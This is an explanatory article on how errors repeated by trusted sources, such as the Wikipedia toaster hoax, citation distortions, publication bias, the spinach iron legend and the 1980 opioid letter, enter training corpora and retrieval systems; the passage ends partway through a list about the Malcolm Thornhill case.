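# How authoritative republication carries errors into training corpora and retrieval indexes

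## How copying makes an error look well sourced

Authoritative republication is the repetition of a claim by a source that readers trust or automated systems treat as reliable, such as a scientific journal, an encyclopedia, a news agency or a major newspaper. This usually helps, because sound findings reach people who would never have seen the original. But repetition also makes a false claim look better supported than it is. A reader who finds the claim in a newspaper, two books and an encyclopedia will probably count four confirmations, though all four may trace back to one person who misread a table or invented the claim.

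The problem is much older than computers, but it now affects AI systems as well as human readers. Companies build language models, the programs behind chatbots, from enormous collections of text that include those same newspapers, books and encyclopedias. Many AI systems also search such documents each time someone asks a question. At several points in both processes, a source's reputation or the number of copies takes the place of checking whether the claim is true.

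### From a weak claim to a cited fact

The usual course has four steps:

1. Someone makes a claim with weak support, or with none.
2. A trusted source repeats it, often without saying where it came from.
3. Later writers cite the trusted source.
4. The origin drops out of sight, because anyone who checks the claim finds the trusted source and stops there.

The trusted source in step 2 typically adds no evidence. It adds its name, and from then on the name is what people cite. (Scholars do something similar when they copy references from the lists in other people's papers, as citation studies have found.)

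"Laundering" is a convenient word for the way republication hides a claim's weak origin, although it suggests a culprit, as in money laundering, and everyone involved can be honest. Some marketers and propagandists do plant stories in small outlets in the hope that bigger ones will pick them up. But a reporter on a deadline who takes a date from an encyclopedia can hide the date's weak origin just as well, and so can a textbook author who later trusts the reporter.

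Circular reporting occurs when several sources seem to confirm a claim but all derive from one. Randall Munroe named Wikipedia's variety "citogenesis" in *Citogenesis*, a November 2011 instalment of his web comic xkcd. In the comic, a user adds to Wikipedia the invented claim that Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key as a student. A rushed writer looks Chu up and repeats the claim in an article. Surprised readers flag the Wikipedia statement for review, and an editor finds the article and adds it as the citation. Other writers then see what looks like a real source and repeat the claim.

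The loop is awkward because the editor in the comic is following a sensible rule. Wikipedia asks for published outside sources so that nobody has to take an anonymous contributor's word. This screens out many invented claims, but it doesn't help when the outside source got its information from Wikipedia, and a citation doesn't show whether it did.

### The man who did not invent the toaster

For about a decade, Wikipedia falsely stated that a Scottish scientist named Alan MacMasters had invented the electric toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The real Alan MacMasters is an aerospace engineer from London.

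The BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, an investigation from November 2022, traces the story to a university lecture on 6 February 2012. The lecturer warned the class against using Wikipedia as a source and mentioned that a friend of his had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex opened the article and swapped in the name of the friend sitting beside him. So the first edit replaced one false name with another, and, as Alex told the BBC, neither student had any idea who had really invented the toaster. (An earlier account, Inverse's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting*, puts the start in 2011.)

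The Daily Mirror soon listed MacMasters's toaster among Britain's life-changing inventions. In February 2013 Alex gave MacMasters an article of his own, illustrated with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian, and over the years he added wilder details. These details spread to media outlets. "I would cite them, and they would become fact," he told the BBC. More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website named MacMasters as the inventor. In 2018 the Bank of England included him on a list of 989 eligible candidates for the new £50 note.

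For ten years, the list of references had discouraged people from checking the Wikipedia article. Then, in July 2022, a 15-year-old schoolboy thought the photograph looked edited and said so on an internet forum, though he did not suspect that the man himself was invented. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion less than 24 hours after the post reached them.

Alex meant to deceive, at least as a joke. He would have had nothing to cite without the Mirror, the book authors and the Bank of England, who presumably did not mean to deceive anyone.

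### Counting sources

An independent source gathers its information separately from the others making the same claim. The dozen books on MacMasters are not independent because they belong to a copy chain, a group of documents linked by copying or rewriting. A careful reader should count the whole chain as one source.

Suppose a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and a newspaper is nine times as likely to print such a claim when it is true as when it is false (a made-up figure for illustration). Finding the claim in that newspaper raises the odds that it is true to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If a second newspaper of the same quality did its own reporting and also printed the claim, the odds rise by another factor of nine, to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the second newspaper copied the first without checking, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

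A reader who finds the first report and five copies, and treats all six as independent, multiplies by nine six times and gets odds of 531,441 to 1, when the evidence supports only 9 to 1. In practice, a copying newspaper may make a phone call before it prints, and then its report adds some evidence. But the size of the mistake explains why copies are so persuasive.

### When the error is official

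The MacMasters claim had no support from the start. Other errors come from an authoritative source, the journal or legislature itself, which later withdraws them, but the withdrawal is usually in a separate document.

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from a US standards body for publishing and libraries, uses the Committee on Publication Ethics' definition. Under it, retraction alerts readers to articles so seriously flawed, whether through honest error or misconduct, that readers cannot rely on their findings. The journal announces the retraction in a separate notice. NISO reserves full removal of the paper for unusual situations, such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy, so the text of a retracted paper normally stays readable.

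An official correction is a published notice that changes a text after release. Journals issue corrections for mistakes that don't invalidate the paper. Under the minimum standards in *Corrections and Version Control*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), the journal should publish a notice, post a new version of the article and mark older electronic versions as superseded. It should also archive those older versions, so the uncorrected text continues to exist. The absence of a notice is weak evidence that a paper is correct. The guidance does not treat evolving science as error, so a result that later research overturns may never get a notice. It also allows an editor to decide that a mistake in a paper more than about ten years old isn't worth correcting.

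Laws work in a similar way. The European Union publishes corrigenda, notices that give the correct wording for a faulty passage. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, explains that a corrigendum leaves the original publication unchanged, while the consolidated version of the law on the EU's website includes the correction. In one of Gracia's examples, the French text of a 2002 directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, and the corrigendum changed this to two. Such notices can come very late. The Council of the European Union (2026) circulated a corrigendum in January of that year for the Greek, French, Italian and Finnish versions of a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food.

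The Internet's technical standards appear in numbered documents called RFCs, which never change after publication. According to RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs*, people report errors, reviewers mark the accurate reports as "Verified", and the website lists the errata beside the document. The downloadable text, PDF and XML files do not include the errata, so an engineer who saves the text file gets the error with no sign that it has been corrected.

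In all these cases, an honest copier who reproduces the official text word for word also copies the mistake. Checking the copy against the original doesn't help, as Gracia points out, because the original contains the same mistake. The copier has to know that the notice exists and look for it.

### How a training corpus is made

A training corpus is the text a language model learns from. Companies build one in roughly four stages, though their practices vary.

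Corpus builders collect most of their text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. They then add collections they consider especially valuable because of their reputation, such as encyclopedias, scientific papers and legislation. Some train on Wikipedia more than once to give it extra weight. Corrections are easily lost at this stage. Gracia observes that if a source holds a text as first published, the correction will be missing unless the collector adds it.

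Next, a quality filter, which is a rule or a classifier, selects the documents that enter the corpus. A rule might remove pages that are very short or that repeat the same line fifty times. A classifier is a model that scores each page, often by its resemblance to text the builders chose as good. Neither checks whether a claim is true, such as the claim that the toaster dates from 1893. A well-written article that names the wrong inventor will score about as well as the same article with the right one, and if the classifier's examples of good writing are reference works, an encyclopedic style will help its score.

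Builders also remove identical or nearly identical text, mainly to save computing time and to keep the model from memorising passages. This deduplication removes some false confirmations too. If forty websites carry the same agency report word for word, it may leave only one copy. But deduplication programs generally compare wording, so if forty journalists rewrite the report in their own words, all forty versions can survive even though they rest on the same agency report.

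In the last stage, training, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Each further document with the same claim tends to push those numbers the same way. The procedure measures how well the model predicts the text, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one. Other things being equal, the model is therefore more likely to repeat a claim that appears in many documents than one that appears once. This is helpful if the documents are independent, but misleading if they are a chain of copies that deduplication missed.

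### How a system answers from retrieved documents

Many questions concern a company's private files or events after a model's training ended. Retrieval-augmented generation handles these questions by fetching relevant passages and placing them in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. The model can then draw on them in its answer.

The operator first builds a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents. Software splits each document into passages and indexes each passage by its words, by a list of numbers that represents its meaning, or by both. As with a corpus, reputation is the obvious guide to which documents to include. A medical index might admit only journal articles, which excludes a lot of unreliable material but still admits any retracted article whose retraction the operator failed to record.

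The search step finds the passages closest to a question. Copies of a claim are all close to the same question, so a search that retrieves one tends to retrieve the others. A ranking step then orders the results, and only the top few reach the model. Some ranking methods use only relevance. Others also use a source's standing, measured for instance by how many sites link to it. With these methods, a newspaper's rewrite of a claim can push a lesser-known page that disproves it out of the top results.

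Finally, the model answers, usually with links to the passages. If four of the five passages name MacMasters and one names someone else, the model may answer MacMasters because that name appears more often. This tendency to favour claims that are repeated in the supplied text is called repetition bias. The reader sees an answer with four references and is in the same position as someone browsing Wikipedia in 2015.

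A status label could interrupt this process by marking a document as retracted, corrected or superseded and giving the date. Gracia proposes that dataset builders attach such a field, pointing to the official notice. Labels are easier to act on in an index than after training. An operator who learns of an error can delete or mark the indexed document the same day, but a trained model has no separate entry for the toaster to delete, because whatever it learned is spread across its internal numbers along with everything else.

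### Why relying on trusted sources is still reasonable

A source's reputation is a good guide to its accuracy. Journals send papers out for review, newspapers employ editors, and both have procedures for admitting mistakes, which most anonymous web pages lack. Journals and newspapers are right more often than sources without these practices. Nobody can check every fact from scratch, and a corpus builder who excluded all journals and encyclopedias because they contain errors would end up with a worse corpus.

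Trust is useful because it lets people skip checking a source, but this means false sentences go unchecked along with the true ones. Errors on a disreputable site are less likely to spread because careful writers don't cite it, but those writers do cite respected journals. The better a source's record, the further its occasional mistake can spread before anyone questions it.

Routine screening makes Wikipedia more reliable overall, but it also leaves behind the errors that are hardest to see. The Wikipedia editor who wrote the account in Inverse patrols recent changes and reports that most vandalism is blatantly obvious, such as teenagers adding themselves to their school's notable alumni or sports fans insulting a rival team. Volunteers remove it all day. The errors that get past them read like facts, with a date and a place, on subjects that few people care enough about to dispute.

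The prevalence of citogenesis is practically impossible to know, according to Inverse, because undetected cases can't be counted. The famous examples are probably also unrepresentative, since hoaxes make good stories and some hoaxers are willing to be interviewed. A figure accidentally miscopied from a journal article thirty years ago has no hoaxer who could reveal the error.

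## Why false claims gain authority as they are cited

Scholarly papers list their sources, so researchers can trace how an error spread. They can collect the papers that make a claim, look up what each one cites in support, and follow the references back to see whether they lead to data.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced citations of one medical claim about sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein better known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein then injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established, and it was guiding research and treatment trials.

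### A citation network for one claim

Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the PubMed index for English-language papers that might connect beta amyloid or its precursors with muscle disease. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He extracted every statement about the claim, with its supporting references, and drew a network in which papers are points and citations are arrows. He classed each of the 675 arrows as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

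Four papers with experimental data supported the claim, all from one laboratory. Two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other, and none included a count of affected muscle fibres. Data in six other papers weakened or refuted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered a total of 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the four supportive papers. They reported that some of the molecules also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so their presence isn't specific to this one.

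The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six contrary papers shared the remaining 6%. Nobody had rebutted the contrary results, but later papers left them out, including papers from the laboratory that had produced some of them. Researchers who built animal and cell models of the disease gave 31 of their 32 citations to primary data to the same four supportive papers.

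The claim then spread through papers that had no new data on it, a process Greenberg calls amplification. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper through others to a source, and found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. The path count exaggerates the imbalance because paths multiply. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, those 14 citations make 40 two-step paths. The citation counts of 636 and 21 better reflect what authors chose to cite, but the paths do show where readers were likely to enter the literature. Some 95% of the paths ran through four review articles by a single research group, and no review mentioned the contrary data.

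Some claims changed as they were cited. One paper had suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to support the flat statement that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 27 papers that made this point about timing, whether as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Nine of their 37 supporting citations led to papers that contained no statement about timing. Authors had turned the hypothesis into a fact by citing one another, without an experiment that established it.

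Some papers also cited contrary data as support for the claim. One of the six contrary papers had found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three papers cited it as confirmation. Over the next ten years, these three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Similar distortions appeared in eight of the nine funded grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health released to Greenberg, who had asked for 27.

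To test whether the omissions mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who made the claim also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. He then ranked the papers in both networks with an algorithm like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages. All ten top papers in the real network endorsed the claim, but in the simulated network five of the six contrary papers also became authorities.

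Greenberg did not test the claim experimentally. He also picked a case that already interested him, so his study can't show how common such networks are. Other researchers have found the same preference for supportive results elsewhere, though it is usually weaker. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that studies that found an effect from this chemical, which is used in plastics, were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not. A meta-analysis across several fields, mostly biomedical, found a similar figure. The gap was much larger among eight major trials of the clot-dissolving drug tPA, which are compared in *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke*. Trials that showed a benefit received more than three times as many citations as neutral trials and nearly ten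 times as many as negative ones.

A training corpus that included all 242 papers Greenberg studied would contain the contrary data, but it would repeat the supportive claim far more often. Deduplication would not remove these repetitions because their wording varies too much.

### References copied from other papers

Greenberg suggests that many authors may not have known about the contrary data. They could easily have missed it if they took their references from the reviews, and there is some evidence that authors often do this.

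When the same misprint appears in the references of two papers, it suggests that the later one copied the reference from another paper, because two authors who each write it out from the original will rarely get the page number wrong in the same way. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury looked at about 4,300 citations to a famous 1973 physics paper. They found 196 with a misprint, but only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

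The simplest estimate treats the first appearance of each misprint as an author's own slip and every repetition as a copy. On that assumption, 45 of the 196 authors, or 23%, wrote their own reference. But an author can also make a fresh mistake while copying from someone else's list, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model that allows for this. Each new author finds the reference in a paper that already cites the original. With probability R the author takes the details from the original, and with probability 1 − R copies them from the citing paper. Either way, the author adds a new misprint with probability M. If N is the number of citations, T the number with misprints and D the number of different misprints, then in the long run:

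R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

For the 1973 paper this gives 22%. A correction for the limited number of citations lowers it to 17%.

In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) applied the model to twelve famous papers. Simulations gave values of R from 10% to 49% for individual papers. When they assumed the same R for all twelve, the median estimate was 18%, with a 95% probability that R is below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

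Simkin and Roychowdhury go further and call the copiers "non-readers". Critics objected that an author may read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from a list at hand. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rigorously prove the copiers didn't read the paper, but they consider it the simplest explanation. They argue that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much work as typing it from the original, and that someone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. This is plausible but not decisive, since an author could have read the paper years before. Their definition also counts as a reader anyone who took the details from a trusted database, even without opening the paper. So R estimates where authors got the reference, and the share who read the paper could be higher or lower.

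Other objections change the numbers less. Some authors repeated their own misprints, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. Some misprints are more likely than others, but a misprint with a one-in-fifty chance would appear about four times among 196, and one appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints against the citing articles and found that 16 were mistakes in the citation database. Misprints are rare, so the method works only for well-known papers. The twelve in the study had about 400 to 4,300 citations each, and authors are more likely to come across an obscure paper directly. For a whole physics journal, *Physical Review D*, Simkin and Roychowdhury put the share of readers at about a third.

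Copying can also make a paper look important. Of roughly 18,500 papers that *Physical Review D* published between 1975 and 1994, 44 had at least 500 citations by 1997. If authors had picked papers purely at random, the chance of any given paper reaching 500 would be practically zero. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, each author picks five papers at random, cites them, and copies each of their references with a probability of 14%. Papers with a few citations then attract more, and the model predicts that about 44 papers will reach 500. Simkin and Roychowdhury chose the five and the 14% to match the data, so the result doesn't prove that merit is irrelevant, but it does mean that a very high citation count can arise without it.

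### How often citations misstate their sources

A copied reference does little harm if the sentence attached to it is accurate, but often the sentence is wrong. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources cited for them. ("Quotation" here means any statement attributed to a source, with or without quotation marks.) The paper estimates that 16.9% of about 32,000 such statements were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

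Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8.0% of statements contained a major error, meaning that the source did not support the statement at all. In one example, a statement that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, cited sources that never mention the syndrome. Another 7.8% contained a minor error, such as turning "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into "42 patients". In the studies that recorded indirect citations, about 5% of statements cited a paper, usually a review, that only reported someone else's finding. Many researchers count this as an error too, because a reader who follows the reference doesn't reach the data.

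The rate has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a higher estimate, 25.4% from 28 studies, because it used a different method. Papers often cite the same reference more than once, and some studies report only the number of references they checked. For those studies, Baethge and Jergas now estimate the number of statements, which gives a larger denominator and a lower error rate. The new method gives 17.0% for the original 28 studies.

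The individual studies differ so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, so the average is only a rough guide for any one field or journal. Error rates were only slightly lower in journals with a higher impact factor. Results from outside medicine are broadly similar. *Beware ‘persuasive communication devices’ when writing and reading scientific articles* gives an estimate of around a quarter for prominent general science journals, counting every citation that doesn't completely support its statement.

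Baethge and Jergas caution that little firm evidence shows how much harm these errors do. A statement can be true even if its reference is wrong, and citing a mistaken paper accurately still spreads the mistake. But errors can accumulate along a chain of citations. If each citation had an independent 8% chance of introducing a major error, a claim would have about a one-in-three chance of picking up at least one after five citations.

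In practice, the steps in a citation chain aren't independent, because authors also copy one another's wording. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe two sociologists who introduced three distortions when quoting a passage from a book by Ortega. Of seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, six repeated all three distortions.

Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, looked for this effect on a much larger scale. They used software to match about 13 million citing sentences with the closest finding in the cited paper, and a trained model to score how well each pair agreed, from 1 for completely different claims to 5 for identical ones. Papers that cited both an original and an intermediary (another paper citing that original) described the original less faithfully, and they did worse when the intermediary had described it badly.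 Chen and colleagues call this the "telephone effect". A low score can reflect harmless paraphrase, but the pattern is what one would expect if authors take their account of a paper from someone else's summary. It fits cases such as a 1980 letter about opioid use by hospital patients, which later authors cited as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general.

### When independent studies mislead

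If journals mostly publish the experiments that support a false claim, it can become an accepted fact even when every citation is accurate and every experiment is independent.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modelled this process mathematically in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*. In their model, researchers test a claim repeatedly. Each test of a false claim has probability α of giving a false positive, and each test of a true claim has probability β of giving a false negative. Every positive result is published, but only a share ρ of negative results is, either because authors don't write them up or because journals don't accept them.

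Readers start with some degree of belief in the claim and update it by Bayes' rule after each published result. A positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − β)/α, and a negative result multiplies them by β/(1 − α), where α is the false-positive rate and β is the false-negative rate. If α is 5% and β is 20%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16 and a negative one divides them by 4.75. The update would be correct if all results were published, as readers wrongly assume.

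Testing stops when the community's belief in a claim crosses one of two thresholds. Under a lax standard, the community accepts the claim as fact above 90% and rejects it below 10%. Under a strict one, the thresholds are 99.9% and 0.1%. If readers start at even odds, a single published positive result raises the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, which is enough for acceptance under the lax standard. Under the strict standard, acceptance takes three positive results in a row, and rejection takes five negative ones.

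If the claim is false, about 50 out of 1,000 tests will come out positive by chance and 950 negative. The table applies the model's formulas to these numbers.

| Share of negative results published | Published results per 1,000 tests | Average effect of each published result on readers' odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 positive, 950 negative | divides them by about 4 |
| 20% | 50 positive, 190 negative | divides them by about 2 |
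| 10% | 50 positive, 95 negative | almost none |
| 4% | 50 positive, 38 negative | multiplies them by about 2.5 |

When negative results are no more than about 9% as likely to be published as positive ones, each further publication tends to make readers more confident in a false claim. Less accurate tests raise this threshold. With a false-negative rate of 40% and strict standards of evidence, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim will probably become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. True claims are almost always accepted in the model, however rarely negative results are published, so nearly all the errors are false claims that become accepted.

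Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim helps only above the break-even point. With a higher threshold, more publications contribute to the verdict, so it depends less on chance and more on the average direction of the literature. If that direction is wrong, a stricter standard can make false acceptance more likely. With a false-positive rate of 25%, this happened whenever journals published less than about 30% of negative results. Questionable research practices make the problem worse. If researchers report a false-positive rate of 5% but try enough analyses to raise the real rate to 25%, some false claims become accepted even when every negative result is published.

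The value of ρ is hard to measure because nobody has a list of unpublished results. Clinical trials are an exception because researchers register them in advance. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive, but only three of the 24 negative trials were published as negative, and another five were rewritten as positive. That puts ρ slightly above 10%, close to the break-even point in the table. A reader who finds papers by following references will see even fewer of the negative results, because authors cite them less.

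Nissen and colleagues did not fit their model to the history of any particular field, and several of its assumptions are pessimistic. Real researchers may lose interest in a claim that produces conflicting results and leave it undecided, and they may need less evidence to drop a claim than to accept it. Negative results may also become easier to publish as a claim becomes established, because they are then surprising. Adding this last effect to the model led to far fewer false claims being accepted.

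### How often science corrects itself

All of these mechanisms work because people judge a claim by the papers they can easily find, and supportive papers are easier to find. They also reinforce one another, because a negative result must be published before anyone can cite it, and cited before others can copy the reference.

Nissen and colleagues expect false facts to conflict with other findings eventually, which gives researchers a reason to look again. One way this can happen is a failed replication, in which researchers repeat a study and don't get its result. This doesn't prove the original wrong, but it should at least make people more careful about citing it. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, examined 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimate that publication of the failed replication reduced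 citations to the original by an average of 14% over 14 years.

Even this modest effect is in some doubt. *Pandora's Box* summarises a study of three large replication projects covering psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had been cited more than those that succeeded, and the gap did not change after the projects reported their results. The two findings may be compatible, since Clark and colleagues found that the decline in citations grew over time, and a study soon after the replications could miss it. Neither finding suggests that researchers quickly abandon a result that fails to replicate, though citation counts are an imperfect measure because some of the later citations may be criticisms. Formal retraction has a stronger effect, cutting citations by more than half, according to *Self-correction in science*.

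For most claims, nobody repeats the original study. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* covers 89 highly cited clinical studies, the kind most likely to be replicated. Only 24 of them had a replication that met the review's criteria.

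## Tracing a claim back to its first source

Few people can repeat a study, but anyone with a library and a search engine can try to find out what a claim rests on. The work has five steps:

1. Write down the exact wording of the claim, and split it up if it makes several statements at once.
2. Look up the source it cites, then the source which that one cites, one step at a time.
3. Record the date of every appearance.
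4. At each step, read the cited page and check that it says what the later text attributes to it.
5. Stop on reaching data, or a text that offers neither data nor a source.

Exact wording matters because people often change a claim when they repeat it. Katherine Frost Bruner, an editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association, warned authors that an inaccurate reference is a worse sin than an incomplete one. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, describes a paper in which Ole Bjørn Rekdal traced this warning through later literature and found that most people who quoted it got her words wrong.

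Someone who goes straight to the oldest reference will miss the place where the claim changed, such as the point in Greenberg's network where a hypothesis was first cited as fact. Skipping step 4 is also risky, even though citations are accurate on average, because error rates can vary widely between papers. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* (2024) reports that 70% of citations to one paper on folic acid and birth defects were inaccurate, compared with about 12% for other papers from the same laboratory.

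Some claims trace back to a source that gives no evidence for them. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer reviewed and gave no evidence for the number. They found 76 academic articles that repeated the estimate, some with a different number or in a different context. The estimate could still be roughly right, but its repetition in those articles is not evidence that it is.

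### Spinach and the decimal point

According to a popular story, spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point. In the story, a nineteenth-century chemist overstated the iron content tenfold, and by the time German chemists found the error in the 1930s, Popeye was already eating spinach for strength. Writers often tell this story to explain why people should check sources.

In *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (2010), the criminologist Sutton describes telling the story of the spinach iron error himself, in a talk in Manchester in December 2009. He wanted references for a paper and expected to find them online in about half an hour. He split the story into four questions: who made the error, who discovered it, whether it led Popeye's creator, Elzie Segar, to choose spinach, and whether Popeye raised American spinach consumption by a third.

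Sutton's own version came from a BBC web page, which Wikipedia also cited. A Guardian article linked to a page at Indiana University. Neither page gave any references. A newsletter for anaesthetists cited a supermarket. The earliest source that any writer's citations led to was a humorous article on scientific fraud by the cancer researcher Terence Hamblin, in the 1981 Christmas issue of the *British Medical Journal*. When Sutton emailed him, Hamblin could not remember where he had got the story but was sure he hadn't made it up. Sutton nevertheless concluded that Hamblin had invented it.

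That was a mistake, and Sutton himself later found the evidence against it. The nutritionist Arnold Bender had told the story in a 1972 lecture and again in the *Spectator*. In his blog post *Spinach*, Hamblin (2010) accepts that he probably got the story from Bender through another writer. He had rechecked the references in his 1981 article, and none of them mentioned Popeye.

Bender was more careful than later writers. He wrote that the fame of spinach "may well have grown from a misplaced decimal point", and he credited a Dutch professor, den Hartog, with tracing it. Nobody has found a publication by den Hartog that says this, so Bender may have heard it in conversation. Bender also wrote that a 1920 German handbook had repeated an inflated figure from Emil von Wolff, a chemist of the 1870s. Sutton checked the handbook and found that its figure came from a different chemist, Haensel, who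 in 1909 had reported 445 mg of iron per 100 g of dried spinach. Modern measurements give about 45 mg. The tenfold discrepancy is therefore real, but it is in Haensel's figure rather than von Wolff's, and it could just as well come from a bad measurement as from a misplaced decimal point.

Mielewczik and Moll (2016), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, searched the German and French sources that Sutton had largely missed. Their findings, with those above, give this order of events:

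| Date | Source | Statement about iron in spinach |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | Wolff's collection of plant analyses | One analysis implies half a gram per 100 g of dried leaves |
| 1892 | Gustav von Bunge, a physiologist in Basel | That number is 16 times too high |
| 1934 | A German pharmacology textbook | Lists results that differ more than tenfold |
| 1960 | A German article for physicians | Textbooks overstate the iron ten times by giving the figure for dried spinach as that for fresh |
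| 1972 | Bender's lecture | The reputation seems to rest on a misplaced decimal point |
| 1979 | A syndicated American news article | A nutrition handbook misplaced the decimal point |
| 1981 | Hamblin's article | The original workers misplaced the decimal point |

Mielewczik and Moll consider Sutton refuted because German writers described a tenfold error years before Bender and Hamblin. They are right about the dates, but the early German texts describe a discrepancy or a confusion of dried with fresh leaves, not a misplaced decimal point. Their best candidate for a misplaced decimal point is in Wolff's table, where the minerals listed for one spinach plant add up to 101.7%. Moving the decimal point in the iron figure would bring the total close to 100%, but they think this is probably not the correct way to read the table. *The wrong old narrative*, a blog post by another researcher who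 has looked for the error, reports a genuine decimal error in *Science* in 1939, but it concerned dried peas and beans.

*Dietetic Notes* (1908) lists spinach at 40 mg of iron per 100 g and includes a warning that the figures are for dried foods. Fresh spinach contains a little under 3 mg per 100 g. Even without misplacing a decimal point, anyone who copied the 40 mg figure and left out the warning would have overstated the iron in fresh spinach more than tenfold.

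Bunge corrected Wolff's figure, but he still found more iron in dried spinach than in most foods, which he reported in a lecture in Munich in 1895. *Nature* ran a short notice, and by 1910 more than 200 newspapers had retold it. One early report gave 36 grams of iron instead of the roughly 36 milligrams Bunge had found. Many later versions of the legend attribute the decimal error to Bunge.

The question about Segar has a firmer answer. In a strip dated 3 July 1932, Popeye says he eats spinach for its vitamin A, and Sutton found no mention of iron in the hundreds of strips he read. Popeye's wording has also changed in the retelling. The Scholarly Kitchen quotes him as saying vitamin A makes people "strong an' helty", while a McGill University article debunking the iron story has "strong and hefty".

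### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In the spinach story, finding a source was hard. The 1980 opioid letter was correctly identified in the papers that cited it, and it contained data, but the papers described it inaccurately.

Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of Boston University Medical Center, examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients who got the drugs. They concluded that addiction is rare in medical patients without such a history. The five-sentence letter gives no information about the doses, how long the patients took the drugs, or any follow-up after they went home.

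Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) looked at every citation of the 1980 letter they could find up to March 2017, and reported the results in a letter to the same journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, titled *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*. They found 608 citations, compared with a median of 11 for eleven other letters from around the same time. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing article portrayed the letter's conclusions. Of the citing articles, 439 (72%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients it described had been in hospital.

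The second figure needs some care, because an article can omit the setting and still describe the letter fairly, for instance if the article is about hospital patients. But many readers wanted to know about people with bad backs or arthritis, who might take opioids for months or years, and the letter has no data on them. Some authors also changed the finding, which was four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients. CBS News quotes one article's statement that a group of pain patients with no history of abuse was "literally at no risk for addiction".

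Citations of the letter rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came out in 1995, more than doubling in 1996, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about long-term treatment. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in a *BMJ* editorial, also think faulty reasoning played a part. That seems likely, though a citation count doesn't measure how many prescriptions the letter influenced. Doctors were also hearing the same reassurance elsewhere. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. The journal that printed the letter published an editor's note about it in 2017, 37 years later.

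### Malcolm Thornhill and the three records of citogenesis

Several books and a large number of web pages credit Sir Malcolm Thornhill with making the first cardboard box in 1817. In June 2018 an editor offered him as an example of made-up information that Wikipedia had spread, on the discussion page of Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents*. Another editor had proposed there in 2016 that every case on the list should come with three records:

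1. the first version of the Wikipedia article that contains the claim, with no citation;
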